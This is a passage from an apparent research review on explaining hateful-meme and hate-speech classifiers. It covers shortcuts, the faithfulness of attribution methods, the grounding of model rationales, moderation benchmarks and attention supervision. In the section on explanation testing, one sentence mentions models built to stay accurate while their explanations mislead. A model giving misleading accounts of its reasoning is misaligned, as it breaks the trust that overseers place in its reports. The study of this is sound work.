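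A classifier can also use both the text and the image without understanding how they interact. For the skunk meme and its two harmless versions, it could give one point for the compliment and one for the skunk, then flag any meme with two points. Adding these separate scores would label all three memes correctly without representing why the pair is insulting. The rule would fail only if the sentence about skunks were harmful over roses, which it is not.

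Training on confounders does not guarantee that a classifier will respond to new ones. In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) took 100 hateful memes showing well-known figures and made harmless versions by swapping the person or rewriting the text. They tested a classifier with separate text and image encoders, which they had trained on Hateful Memes, including its confounders. Its macro-F1 was 0.75 when only the text changed and 0.43 when only the picture changed. The picture test may be harder, since detecting a swapped person requires recognising faces. Still, 0.43 is poor for a model whose training data included changes of picture.

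The organisers of a later competition made the dataset harder by adding harmless versions that VisualBERT, an early model for images and text, had misclassified. This targets shortcuts VisualBERT had learned, but other models may have learned different ones.

### Shortcuts and misreports

A classifier takes a shortcut when it uses evidence a moderator would reject. An explanation misreports when it names evidence the classifier did not use. These two faults can combine in the following ways for a meme whose caption and picture are harmful only together.

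| | Explanation names the caption alone | Explanation names caption and picture |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier uses the caption alone | Faithful, exposes the shortcut | Misreport, hides the shortcut |
| Classifier uses caption and picture | Misreport, hides sound evidence | Faithful |

All four combinations can produce the correct label. Confounders raise the training loss when a model uses the shortcut, but they don't correct a misreport by an attribution method or a separate explainer, because neither affects the label. A model that writes its rationale before its label is a partial exception, since reinforcement learning on labels can change the rationale.

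*On Explaining Multimodal Hateful Meme Detection Models* (Hee, Lee and Chong, 2022) describes what looks like a shortcut. VisualBERT wrongly flagged a harmless meme captioned "goat meat is very popular in Islamic countries". The researchers traced the error to the word "Islamic". The model's attention linked that word to hardly any part of the picture, so they suspected a bias in how the model handled text. If they are right, an explanation that highlights "Islamic" is faithful and exposes the shortcut.

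Two equally accurate classifiers can give different explanations, each faithful to its own model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one of many equally good models. Retraining can therefore change the explanation without changing accuracy.

This weakens one way of testing explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some researchers assume two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. On that assumption, a method that explains the two models differently must be unfaithful. But models can agree on a test set and still differ on other inputs. The text-only and combined rules agree on all 100 memes before the ten new ones are added, yet faithful explanations of the two rules should differ. Researchers have also built models that stay accurate while their explanations mislead.

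### Measuring the contributions of text and image

Hee and colleagues made an early attempt to find out what hateful-meme models had learned from label training. They trained two models, ViLBERT and VisualBERT, each with and without extra pre-training on captioned images, and examined 500 memes from Hateful Memes. For each meme, they calculated the gradient of the output with respect to every word and image region, which indicates how strongly the output responds to a small change in that word or region. They normalised the gradients and summed them separately for text and image. The last column below gives the accuracy that Kiela and colleagues had reported for the same four designs on their validation set.

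| Model | Text total | Image total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 3.18 | 4.10 | 63.2% |
| VisualBERT | 3.01 | 7.71 | 65.0% |
| ViLBERT, extra pre-training | 3.13 | 4.15 | 66.1% |
| VisualBERT, extra pre-training | 3.11 | 6.44 | 65.9% |

Hee and colleagues compared total gradients and concluded that the image contributed more than the text. But as they acknowledge, each meme had 100 image regions and an average of 14 words, so the image total had many more terms. Dividing each total by its count gives an average gradient per word roughly three to five times that per image region, so the conclusion depends on whether one compares totals or averages.

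The models in the last two rows were almost equally accurate and had nearly the same text total, but one had an image total more than 50% higher. This is only a loose comparison, because the accuracies come from separate training runs and the architectures differ, but it fits the argument that accuracy doesn't determine the balance between text and image.

A different method gave the opposite result two years later. Aggarwal and colleagues used Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one part of the input to many random selections of the others. They cut each picture into roughly as many patches as the text had tokens, which removes most of the imbalance in counts. For their classifier with separate encoders, text accounted for 83% of the contribution on average. When they added machine-written descriptions of the images to the training text, text's share fell to 52%. The two studies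 used different methods and different types of classifier, so we can't tell from them which difference reversed the result.

A meme's text and image are also hard to separate. In *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025), a CLIP classifier that received only images clearly outperformed one that received only text, probably because CLIP can read the words printed on the picture. A heat map over the image may therefore be highlighting text.

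### Building concepts into VisualBERT

A more direct way to check an attribution is to build a classifier with parts that researchers can switch off. Bandyopadhyay, Hasanuzzaman and Ekbal (2024), in *Seeing Through VisualBERT*, did this with 18 concepts such as "holocaust", "racism" and "misogynistic". Along with the meme $x$, their version of VisualBERT receives a weighted sum of concept vectors,

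$$u = \sum_{i=1}^{18} w_i c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the vector for concept $i$ and its weight $w_i$ depends partly on the meme's text. Setting $w_i$ to zero gives a new sum $u_{-i}$. The effect of the concept on the prediction is then

$$\text{effect}_i = \big|\,p(\hat y \mid x, u) - p(\hat y \mid x, u_{-i})\,\big|.$$

If the classifier had been trained only on labels, it could have ignored the concepts, because the meme alone usually contains enough information to predict the label. The researchers added an adversarial training term to discourage this. It made the meme alone and the concepts alone poor predictors, so the classifier had to use them together. They also added a step they call de-confounding, which was meant to stop the network from reconstructing a deleted concept from related ones, such as "holocaust" from "nazism".

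The classifier reached an F1 of 70.4% on memes held back from the Hateful Memes training set. The researchers ranked the 18 concepts for each meme by measured effect and compared that ranking with those from six attribution methods. In the table, Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The last column shows how well a simple simulator could predict the classifier's label from the ranking alone.

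| Ranking | Kendall's tau with measured effects | Simulator F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured effects | 1 | 0.46 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 0.859 | 0.42 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.017 | 0.53 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.010 | 0.45 |
| DeepLIFT | −0.001 | 0.65 |
| Input × gradient | −0.001 | 0.67 |
| DeepLIFT-SHAP | −0.003 | 0.68 |

An F1 of 70.4% does not show which ranking to trust. The simulator scores do not help either, because the three rankings that best predicted the label were unrelated to the measured effects. This may be due to leakage, since the annotators gave the concept "funny" to the harmless memes and a ranking could reveal the label by where it placed "funny".

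The near-zero correlations probably make the attribution methods look worse than they are. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues show that methods such as Integrated Gradients would approximately match the measured effects if applied to one concept at a time, starting from a zero vector. But they applied the methods to all the concepts together, without de-confounding. Signs may also matter, because the measured effect is an absolute change, while most of these methods can give negative scores. If the researchers ranked the signed scores, a concept that strongly lowered the probability would rank near the top by measured effect but near the bottom by attribution score.

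They also removed one training component at a time and counted how many of the top five concepts matched those that annotators had chosen for the meme, which measures plausibility. For the ranking by measured effects, the matching share was 18% with the full method, 14% without the adversarial term, 14% when the concept weights no longer depended on the meme, and 20% without de-confounding. The researchers kept de-confounding anyway because without it a few concepts dominated the rankings regardless of the meme. They did not report accuracy or simulator scores for these reduced versions, so the ablations cannot show whether accuracy and plausibility moved together.

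The classifier correctly labelled one antisemitic meme from the test set as offensive, but none of the five concepts with the largest measured effects matched the annotators' choices. GradientSHAP still ranked "racism", "holocaust" and "genocide" highly, all of which fit the meme. If the measured effects are right, the classifier relied on a shortcut, and someone reading the GradientSHAP ranking would miss it because the ranking looks sensible.

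### Hiding parts of a meme

More recent vision-language models can also score well without sound evidence. For *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) made 5,000 memes from 500 basic designs, each in ten versions aimed at different groups. The designs cover 25 ways of using text and images, including disguised slurs, sarcasm and harmless replies to hate. The table shows macro-F1 for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. Steering here means adding small learned vectors to the model's internal activations while its weights stay frozen.

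| Version of the model | Hateful Memes | FBHM |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 68.3 | 46.0 |
| Fine-tuned on Hateful Memes | 74.1 | 45.5 |
| Fine-tuned, then steered with 500 FBHM memes | 76.0 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning on Hateful Memes labels raised the score on that dataset by almost six points but did not raise it on FBHM. The steered version is only two points better on Hateful Memes but 29 points better on FBHM, so models with similar scores on the first dataset behaved very differently on the second. Some of the FBHM gain may come from familiarity with that dataset's style and its high share of hateful memes, since the steering examples were drawn from it.

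To see what the predictions depended on, the researchers then selected 50 predictions of each type, 200 in all, from a version of the model that they had fine-tuned on MAMI and then steered. They divided each image into patches, hid the text or one patch at a time, and checked whether the label changed. *Exploring the Limits of Zero Shot Vision Language Models* (2024) had used a similar method on 799 misclassified memes, whitening 5 to 12 regions in turn. Whitening a region sometimes corrected the label of a harmless meme that the model had wrongly flagged. The paper reported no regular pattern in why this worked for such memes from Harm-C and Harm-P, and called for more research.

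| Prediction (50 memes each) | Only hiding text changed the label | Only hiding part of the image did | Either did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, correctly flagged | 1 | 2 | 5 | 42 |
| Hateful, missed | 5 | 1 | 27 | 17 |
| Harmless, wrongly flagged | 2 | 7 | 10 | 31 |
| Harmless, correctly passed | 9 | 6 | 12 | 23 |

Hiding either the text or part of the image corrected 27 of the 50 missed hateful memes, or 54% (95% confidence interval 40% to 67%). Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model had combined text and image but based its label on the meme's friendly surface. That is possible, but with only two labels, any change to a wrong label makes it right, whether or not the model detected the hate. These memes may have been close to the decision threshold, where a white patch can change the label. The table doesn't show whether they were, because it records changes of label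 without the underlying probabilities.

For 84% of the correctly flagged memes, no single change altered the label. The researchers take this as a sign that the model merges text and image into one robust concept. Overlapping evidence would produce the same result, as with the placard whose slogan also appears in the caption. The prompt also contains the extracted text, so if the researchers covered only the printed words, the model still received them. The label was equally stable for 62% of the wrongly flagged harmless memes, so stability is not a sign that the model interpreted the meme correctly.

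## Whether more accurate systems give better-grounded rationales

When a classifier explains its label in sentences, a reader can check the stated facts against the meme. Wang and colleagues, in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*, automated this check for nine ways of prompting or training a vision-language model and also reported label accuracy. Most systems that were more accurate than the simplest one gave less well-grounded rationales than it did, but so did most systems that were no more accurate. Accuracy was therefore a poor guide to grounding, and the study gives only weak evidence of a trade-off between the two.

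### Scoring a rationale

A language model first splits the rationale $r$ into clauses, sets aside opinions, and breaks the rest into small statements $e_1, \dots, e_n$. A vision-language model, the verifier, then looks at the image $I$ and decides whether it supports each statement, with $s(e_i, I) = 1$ for yes and 0 for no. The visual evidence score is the share of supported statements:

$$\text{VES}(r, I) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e_i, I).$$

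Suppose a new version of the skunk meme shows a skunk near two children, and a classifier generates this rationale: "A black-and-white skunk is spraying three children. The meme mocks children by saying that they smell." The first sentence contains five statements.

| Statement | Type | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| There is a skunk | Visual | Yes |
| The skunk is black and white | Attribute | Yes |
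| There are children | Visual | Yes |
| There are three children | Attribute | No |
| The skunk is spraying the children | Relation | No |

The visual evidence score is 3/5, or 0.6. The second sentence is an interpretation, so it does not count.

A separate safety attribution score covers the interpretation. A judge model reads the rationale without the image and picks out the target, type or stance that it names, $\hat a$, with $\hat a = \varnothing$ if it names no harm. Let $a^*$ be the annotators' choice, $y$ their label and $\hat y$ the predicted label, where 1 means harmful. Wang and colleagues define three errors:

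$$\begin{aligned}
\text{over-flagging:} \quad & y = 0,\ \hat y = 1,\ \hat a \neq \varnothing,\\
\text{under-flagging:} \quad & y = 1,\ \hat y = 0,\ \hat a = \varnothing,\\
\text{mis-attribution:} \quad & y = 1,\ \hat y = 1,\ \hat a \neq a^*.
\end{aligned}$$

With $\overline{H}$ for the rate of each error among the relevant memes,

$$\text{SAS} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}\left(\overline{H}_{\text{OF}} + \overline{H}_{\text{UF}} + \overline{H}_{\text{MA}}\right).$$

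Rates of 10%, 4% and 16% would give a score of 0.90. Suppose the annotators marked the skunk meme as harmful to an individual, the person the caption addresses. A classifier that flags the meme but names children as the target makes a mis-attribution. Wang and colleagues score attributions only when the rationale has no visual errors, so this error would count only if the classifier had described the picture correctly.

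A classifier can get a high visual evidence score by stating very little. For example, "There is a skunk" scores 1 but explains nothing. The score can also penalise true background knowledge. In one of the paper's examples, a rationale identifies a character as Rimmer from the television series *Red Dwarf* and correctly says that Chris Barrie played him. The researchers list the statement as a hallucination because the image has no actor credit. Understanding many memes depends on recognising a person or a scene, so this rule may count some useful statements as errors.

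The attribution score depends partly on label accuracy. Two of its three errors, over-flagging and under-flagging, can occur only when the label is wrong, and only mis-attribution concerns correctly labelled memes. A system with fewer false alarms might therefore score better without writing better rationales for the memes it already labelled correctly. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the paper does not specify which memes each rate covers. The judging prompts also differ from the formulas. By the formula, a system over-flags whenever it flags a harmless meme and names any harm, but the judge is instructed to count this as over-flagging only if no reasonable reader could accept the harmful reading, given the facts in the rationale.

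### Nine systems on four datasets

In the baseline, called direct reasoning, the model describes the meme, explains why it is or is not harmful, and gives a verdict. Three methods add more reasoning in words. U-CoT+ converts the meme into a text description and reasons from that. MIND retrieves similar memes, derives rules from them and has two copies of the model debate. ALARM derives cues from memes that are easy to label. The other five methods let the model inspect parts of the image again. Visual CoT, DyFo and ZoomEye do this through prompting and search. DeepEyes and Thyme use reinforcement learning, with rewards that include one for a correct answer.

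Wang and colleagues tested these systems on Harm-C, Harm-P, MAMI and PrideMM, using five open vision-language models from the Qwen family. The main results are for Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. These results allow 56 comparisons between a more elaborate method and direct reasoning with a model listed at the same size. The table shows six of them, in percent.

| Dataset and model | Method | Accuracy, direct → method | Visual evidence, direct → method |
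|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-C, 7B | Thyme | 66.4 → 78.9 (+12.5) | 73.3 → 71.4 (−1.9) |
| MAMI, 32B | DeepEyes | 69.3 → 82.8 (+13.5) | 80.6 → 74.1 (−6.5) |
| Harm-C, 32B | MIND | 60.5 → 68.6 (+8.1) | 69.1 → 55.6 (−13.5) |
| Harm-P, 32B | ZoomEye | 60.3 → 59.4 (−0.9) | 74.5 → 59.0 (−15.5) |
| Harm-C, 7B | Visual CoT | 66.4 → 70.3 (+3.9) | 73.3 → 74.5 (+1.2) |
| Harm-C, 32B | ALARM | 60.5 → 66.4 (+5.9) | 69.1 → 73.3 (+4.2) |

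Switching away from direct reasoning usually made the rationales less well grounded, whether or not the labels became more accurate. Visual evidence fell in 41 of the 47 comparisons in which accuracy rose, and in eight of the nine in which accuracy stayed the same or fell. Larger gains in accuracy did not go with larger losses in grounding, since the correlation between the two changes across all 56 comparisons is about 0.05.

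The methods differ from the baseline in many ways that could explain this. U-CoT+ reasons from a text description, so any mistake in the description can carry over into the rationale. Some methods may also produce more hard statements and fewer easy ones, such as "there is a man".

Thyme and DeepEyes come closest to isolating the effect of training on labels, because their training rewarded correct answers. They made the largest accuracy gains of the methods compared here, but their visual evidence scores fell in seven of eight comparisons. Only Thyme on PrideMM improved on both scores. Thyme's losses elsewhere were at most 1.9 points, which could be noise. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, but if scores for individual rationales on Harm-C had a standard deviation of 25 points, each average over 354 memes would have a standard error of about 1.3 points. DeepEyes lost 2.9 to 6.5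 points, and the 6.5-point loss, on MAMI's 1,000 test memes, is probably real.

The DeepEyes comparison may use the wrong baseline. The paper lists DeepEyes with the 32B results, but its appendix describes training it from the 7B model. If the appendix is right, the proper baseline is direct reasoning with the 7B model, and the loss of visual evidence on MAMI grows to 7.3 points. The choice of baseline affects the attribution results more. Against the 32B baseline, DeepEyes has a lower attribution score on all four datasets, by 7.0 to 10.3 points. Against the 7B baseline, its score is lower on two datasets and higher on two, with no difference larger than 3.2 points.

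A similar doubt applies to ALARM, because its accuracies are identical at both model sizes on all four datasets while its visual evidence scores differ. The labels and rationales behind its result in the last row of the table, one of only six results in which both measures rose, may therefore come from different runs.

### How accurate the systems were

Some of these accuracy gains start from a very low baseline. Pramanick and colleagues count 230 harmless memes among the 354 in Harm-C's test set, so always answering "harmless" would score 65.0%. Direct reasoning with the 7B model got only five more memes right than that, and with the 32B model it did worse. A method that raises the 32B model's accuracy from 60.5% to 66.4% may mostly be making it flag fewer memes as harmful. A balanced measure such as macro-F1 would help distinguish this from better recognition of harm, but Wang and colleagues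 report only accuracy.

On Harm-P, where always answering "harmless" gives 51.3%, the Qwen2.5-VL systems scored between 56.9% and 65.1%. In 2021, Pramanick and colleagues had reached 89.8% with MOMENTA, a classifier trained on the dataset, and 80.1% with a text-only classifier. On Harm-C, MOMENTA reached 83.8%, compared with 78.9% for Thyme. The rationale study therefore covers mostly weak classifiers. A system might have to describe images more accurately to reach 90%, or it might reach 90% by using shortcuts in the dataset. The text-only result on Harm-P suggests that shortcuts could raise accuracy substantially.

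### Larger models

Comparing two sizes of one model with the same direct prompt removes differences between methods. Wang and colleagues conclude that a larger model does not reliably improve grounding. The results differ between the two generations of Qwen models.

| | Harm-C | Harm-P | MAMI | PrideMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, Qwen2.5-VL, 7B → 32B | 66.4 → 60.5 | 56.9 → 60.3 | 71.4 → 69.3 | 60.2 → 62.5 |
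| Visual evidence, Qwen2.5-VL | 73.3 → 69.1 | 76.4 → 74.5 | 81.4 → 80.6 | 75.7 → 73.8 |
| Accuracy, Qwen3, 8B → 32B | 65.0 → 65.0 | 58.3 → 58.3 | 71.8 → 74.4 | 66.3 → 66.5 |
| Visual evidence, Qwen3 | 72.5 → 75.6 | 73.4 → 75.6 | 81.4 → 85.5 | 74.6 → 76.8 |

The larger Qwen2.5-VL model scored lower for visual evidence than the smaller one on every dataset, although it was more accurate on two. The larger Qwen3 model scored higher for visual evidence on every dataset but was only as accurate as the smaller one on Harm-C and Harm-P, so grounding can apparently improve without any change in accuracy.

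The Qwen3 result may be partly an artefact of how the statements were checked. The verifier, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, is apparently the same model as the larger Qwen3 classifier. A model that mistakes a bonnet for a Santa hat when writing a rationale may make the same mistake when checking it. Using a verifier from another company, or having people check a sample, would show how much this affects the result.

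With direct reasoning, the larger models also scored higher on attribution than the smaller ones on all four datasets in both generations, by 6.8 to 13.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL. On Harm-C, the larger Qwen2.5-VL model had a higher attribution score even though its labels and descriptions were less accurate than the smaller model's.

### Where the visual errors occur

Across datasets and methods, statements about attributes (colours and counts) and relations (how people and objects interact) generally failed more often than statements about which people and objects are present. In one rationale, the model described Thanos, a film villain raising his fist, as a video-game hero holding a gun. Such errors can change who appears to be threatening whom.

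Looking at the image again should help with such details. Wang and colleagues found that DyFo often left its visual tools unused. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it used a tool on 21.2% of Harm-P memes and cropped to less than 85% of the image on only 11.9% of memes. They suggest that infrequent and unfocused inspection limits grounding.

Their results give this explanation little support. The larger Qwen3 model used tools most often, on 51.3% to 66.1% of memes, and made the most focused crops, but its visual evidence scores were 1.2 to 4.7 points lower with DyFo than with direct reasoning. Qwen3.5-27B used tools on only 1.6% of MAMI memes, and its score there was almost unchanged. More frequent inspection did not improve grounding in these comparisons, although it might if the model chose better regions. Wang and colleagues later trained a model by rewarding tool use that improves grounding.

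Visual errors do not always lead to wrong labels. Thyme misread a spray bottle as hand sanitiser but still correctly flagged the meme, whose caption joked about suicide. In another case, it described a bottle of bleach as cough drops in a meme that presents the bleach as medicine against the coronavirus, and it labelled the meme harmless. That error may have caused the wrong label, but the rationale alone is not enough to establish this. Testing it would require changing "cough drops" to "bleach" in the rationale, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the label changed.

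### Harmful memes flagged for the wrong reason

Mis-attribution occurs when a system correctly flags a harmful meme and describes the picture without a detected error, but names a different target, type or stance from the annotators. The table shows how often this happened with direct reasoning, calculated as 100% minus the scores that Wang and colleagues report.

| Model | Harm-C (target) | Harm-P (target) | MAMI (type) | PrideMM (stance) |
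|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8B | 14.3% | 27.1% | 16.1% | 45.1% |
| Qwen3, 32B | 21.6% | 19.6% | 8.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 20.5% | 35.6% | 18.3% | 40.9% |

On Harm-C and Harm-P, about one in seven to one in three of these correct flags came with the wrong kind of target. The PrideMM rates are harder to interpret because the judge is prompted to say whom the meme attacks, while the reference annotation is the meme's stance. This mismatch may account for some of the errors. On MAMI, a meme can have several types of misogyny, but the judge is prompted for one.

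A system can also attribute harm to the right target while grounding its rationale poorly in the image. With the 8B Qwen3 model on Harm-C, U-CoT+ raised accuracy from 65.0% to 70.6% and cut mis-attribution from 14.3% to 3.1%, but the visual evidence score fell from 72.5% to 55.9%. The method explicitly looks for hidden targets when it turns the meme into text, which may explain why it names them well. A moderator who checked only the named victim would not notice that the description of the image had become less accurate.

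In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran four older models on 500 memes from Hateful Memes and read the justifications. LLaVA-7B correctly flagged a misogynistic meme but quoted a phrase that was not in it. GPT-4o mini correctly flagged a racist meme but objected to a neutral part of its wording and ignored the part that made it racist. These are individual examples, and the researchers do not report how often correct labels came with flawed justifications.

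They infer that the models reached their labels through these mistakes, but this is unlikely because the prompt required the classification before the justification. The invented phrase could have influenced the label only if the model had already formed it internally. The examples are good evidence of poor grounding and poor plausibility, but neither they nor the visual evidence score shows what produced the labels.

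*Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) covers a different task, but unlike these harm classifier studies, it sorted outputs by both whether the prediction was correct and whether the rationale was valid, meaning grounded in the image and consistent with the decision. After fine-tuning on written reasoning, the share of outputs with an incorrect prediction and an invalid rationale fell from 21.8% to 5.9% across four models with five random seeds each. Predictions and rationales can therefore improve together, but the link between them varied by model, so a correct prediction was not always a strong sign of a valid rationale.

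### Quotations that affect the prediction

For text, Hu and Lee (2026), in *HateXScore*, come closer to measuring faithfulness. They asked seven language models to label posts as hateful or not and explain the label. HateXScore averages four scores: whether the explanation states a conclusion, whether its quotations affect the prediction, whether it names a protected group, and whether these parts fit together. To test the quotations, they mask the quoted words and recalculate the probability of hate. With $p$ for the original probability and $p_{\text{mask}}$ for the new one, the quotation score is

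$$\text{QF} = \begin{cases} |p - p_{\text{mask}}| & \text{if the model predicted hateful,}\\ 1 - |p - p_{\text{mask}}| & \text{if it predicted not hateful,}\end{cases}$$

and 0 if the explanation quotes nothing or the whole post. For a hateful prediction, this is the size of the change that comprehensiveness measures.

The table shows the results on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 test posts.

| Model | Accuracy | Quotation score |
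|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-8B | 0.927 | 0.751 |
| GPT-4o | 0.922 | 0.813 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.853 | 0.156 |
| Gemma-27B | 0.851 | 0.334 |
| Gemma-9B | 0.838 | 0.554 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.832 | 0.632 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.704 | 0.096 |

The two most accurate models also have the highest quotation scores, and the least accurate has the lowest. The four models in between have accuracies from 0.832 to 0.853 and quotation scores from 0.156 to 0.632, but among them quotation scores fall as accuracy rises. A very accurate model may be more likely to quote words that matter to its prediction, but accuracy could not have been used to identify the best explanations among the middle four.

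The formula gives high scores to models that seldom flag anything, because a model that predicts "not hateful" gets almost full marks for quoting words that have no effect on its prediction. Given two worked examples, GPT-4o labelled almost everything in HASOC, another set of posts, as harmless. Its F1 score was therefore only 0.057, but its overall HateXScore was 0.933. Most of the explanations for these labels named a protected group, so the consistency part of the HateXScore should have been low under the paper's definition. Hu and Lee report 0.996, so their code must use a different rule from the printed one.

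Human annotators saw some of the explanations, along with the posts and predictions. When GPT-4o disagreed with the dataset's label, the annotators sided with the model 74.8% of the time if the explanation's HateXScore was above 0.5, and 22.7% of the time otherwise. High-scoring explanations may help reveal wrong labels in the dataset, in which case accuracy is unreliable for those posts. The explanations could also have persuaded the annotators. Having a second group judge the posts without the explanations would help distinguish these possibilities.

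### Correct verdicts and the rules behind them

Platforms usually remove a post because it breaks a rule, and the rule may have exceptions. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply such rules to images with text. They broke public policies on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic content into 93 small rules and recorded 92 relations between them. For example, a rule that allows graphic violence when the purpose is to raise awareness may override a rule that bans it. More than half of the benchmark's 2,166 cases lack information that could change the verdict.

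Ten models had to identify which rules applied, how the rules related, whether the evidence was sufficient, and what the verdict should be once the missing information arrived. Claude Opus 4.6 was best at finding the applicable rules, with a macro-F1 of 69.3, and Gemini 3.1 was best at relating them, with a score of 64.8. Human experts scored 91.2 and 86.7 on these two tasks. LLaVAGuard-7B, a moderation model, had the highest F1 of all on rules about visible content, at 83.7, but scored only 4.7 on relations between rules. It often recognised the forbidden content without identifying whether an exception applied.

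The last task shows how a model can reach correct verdicts without using the relevant facts. Lu and colleagues told models a post's audience, such as children, or its purpose, such as medical education, and asked whether the post complied with the policy. The final column below gives the share of cases in which a model got the verdict right under every context tested.

| Model | Accuracy, post breaks the rules | Accuracy, post complies | Right in every context |
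|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.4% | 63.1% | 34.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.9% | 39.5% | 35.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 99.5% | 22.4% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 99.9% | 5.2% | 6.0% |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also the smaller model in Wang and colleagues' main results, judged that nearly every post broke the rules. It was right about almost all the posts that did break them, but the audience and purpose hardly influenced those verdicts. Any explanation that cited the audience would probably have been unfaithful.

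Claude Opus 4.6 was far more balanced, but it judged only 34.7% of cases correctly in every context. If each case had one version that complied and one that did not, and errors on the two were independent, its accuracies would imply about 45%. The lower figure is what one would expect if the model often repeated its verdict when the context changed. Lu and colleagues scored the rules and the verdicts in separate tasks and did not count how often a correct verdict came with the correct rules, so the benchmark does not directly measure how often a model reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons.

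## Training attention and attributions to match human rationales

A loss computed only from labels doesn't measure which evidence a classifier uses, so researchers have also tried training classifiers on the evidence. A common method adds a penalty for the distance between the words a classifier weights most and the words that annotators highlighted. This directly rewards plausibility, but it improves faithfulness only if the classifier comes to depend on the highlighted words and its explanation shows that it does. The main experiments with this method use text, so any conclusions about memes are inferences.

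### The penalty for a five-word sentence

Let $a_i$ be the share of the classifier's attention or attribution that falls on word $i$, and $r_i$ the share that the annotators' highlights assign to it. Each set of shares adds up to 1. A common form of the loss is

$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}, \qquad L_{\text{align}} = -\sum_i r_i \log a_i,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose annotators highlight "smell" and "skunk" in the sentence "you smell like a skunk". Each of these words then has a target of 0.5, and the other three have a target of 0. If the classifier puts 0.6 of its attention on "you" and 0.1 on each other word, the penalty is $-0.5\log 0.1 - 0.5\log 0.1 = 2.30$. The last column of the table gives an alternative penalty, the average squared difference from a target of 1 for highlighted words and 0 for the rest.

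| Attention on "you", "smell", "like", "a", "skunk" | Cross-entropy penalty | Squared-error penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.40 |
| 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.28 |
| 0.05, 0.40, 0.05, 0.05, 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 0, 0.50, 0, 0, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.10 |

The last row is the best possible score for this sentence, so neither penalty can reach zero.

Whether the penalty changes the evidence a classifier uses depends on whether it applies to attributions or attention. For the simple classifier with score $z = at + bv$, the weights $(4, 0)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(0, 4)$ all had the same label loss. If annotators marked text and image equally, a penalty on gradient-based attributions would favour $(2, 2)$, which uses both. A penalty on attention is less certain to change the evidence used. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each,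 and researchers may supervise only one of these 144 heads. The classifier could match the annotators' highlights in that head and still pass the evidence it relies on through the other heads.

### HateXplain

*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known dataset for this purpose. It contains 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three crowd workers labelled each post hateful, offensive or normal, and two or three highlighted the words that justified a hateful or offensive label. They highlighted about 5.5 words per post, out of an average of 23. Mathew and colleagues averaged the highlights and converted them into target shares of attention, with equal shares for every word in a normal post. They then trained a recurrent network and BERT, each with and without the attention penalty.

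In the table, token F1 measures plausibility as the overlap between the explanation's words and the annotators' words. Each cell gives the score without the penalty, then with it.

| Model and explanation | Accuracy | Token F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, attention | 62.1% → 62.9% | 0.369 → 0.506 | 0.278 → 0.281 | 0.001 → 0.039 |
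| Recurrent network, LIME | 62.1% → 62.9% | 0.386 → 0.407 | 0.308 → 0.343 | −0.075 → −0.075 |
| BERT, attention | 69.0% → 69.8% | 0.497 → 0.411 | 0.447 → 0.424 | 0.057 → 0.160 |
| BERT, LIME | 69.0% → 69.8% | 0.468 → 0.452 | 0.436 → 0.500 | 0.008 → 0.004 |

Accuracy rose by 0.8 points for both models. With about 1,900 test posts, the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.1 points, so the results show no loss of accuracy from the penalty, and the small gain may be due to chance.

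Plausibility rose for the recurrent network but fell for BERT. The fall is surprising because the penalty was meant to make BERT's attention resemble the highlights. Mathew and colleagues report that larger values of the penalty weight $\lambda$ improved label scores, plausibility and sufficiency but reduced comprehensiveness. They chose $\lambda = 100$ for its label performance, so a different value might have produced better explanations.

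The two BERT rows describe the same pair of classifiers. After training with the penalty, removing the five words that LIME ranked highest lowered the probability more than before, which suggests that the classifier relied more on a few words. Removing the five words with the most attention lowered the probability slightly less than before. The classifier may therefore have changed which evidence it used, while its attention became a worse guide to that evidence.

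### Eleven weights for one attention head

In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) varied the weight of the penalty from 0 to 100. Their method, Supervised Rational Attention, applies the squared-error penalty to one attention head of BERT, and only on hateful and offensive posts. They tested it on HateXplain and on HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments. The table shows five of the eleven weights.

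| Penalty weight | Macro-F1, English | Token F1, English | Macro-F1, Portuguese | Token F1, Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.671 | 0.122 | 0.903 | 0.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.670 | 0.540 | 0.916 | 0.574 |
| 1 | 0.685 | 0.619 | 0.916 | 0.693 |
| 10 | 0.683 | 0.648 | 0.906 | 0.750 |
| 100 | 0.694 | 0.678 | 0.905 | 0.771 |

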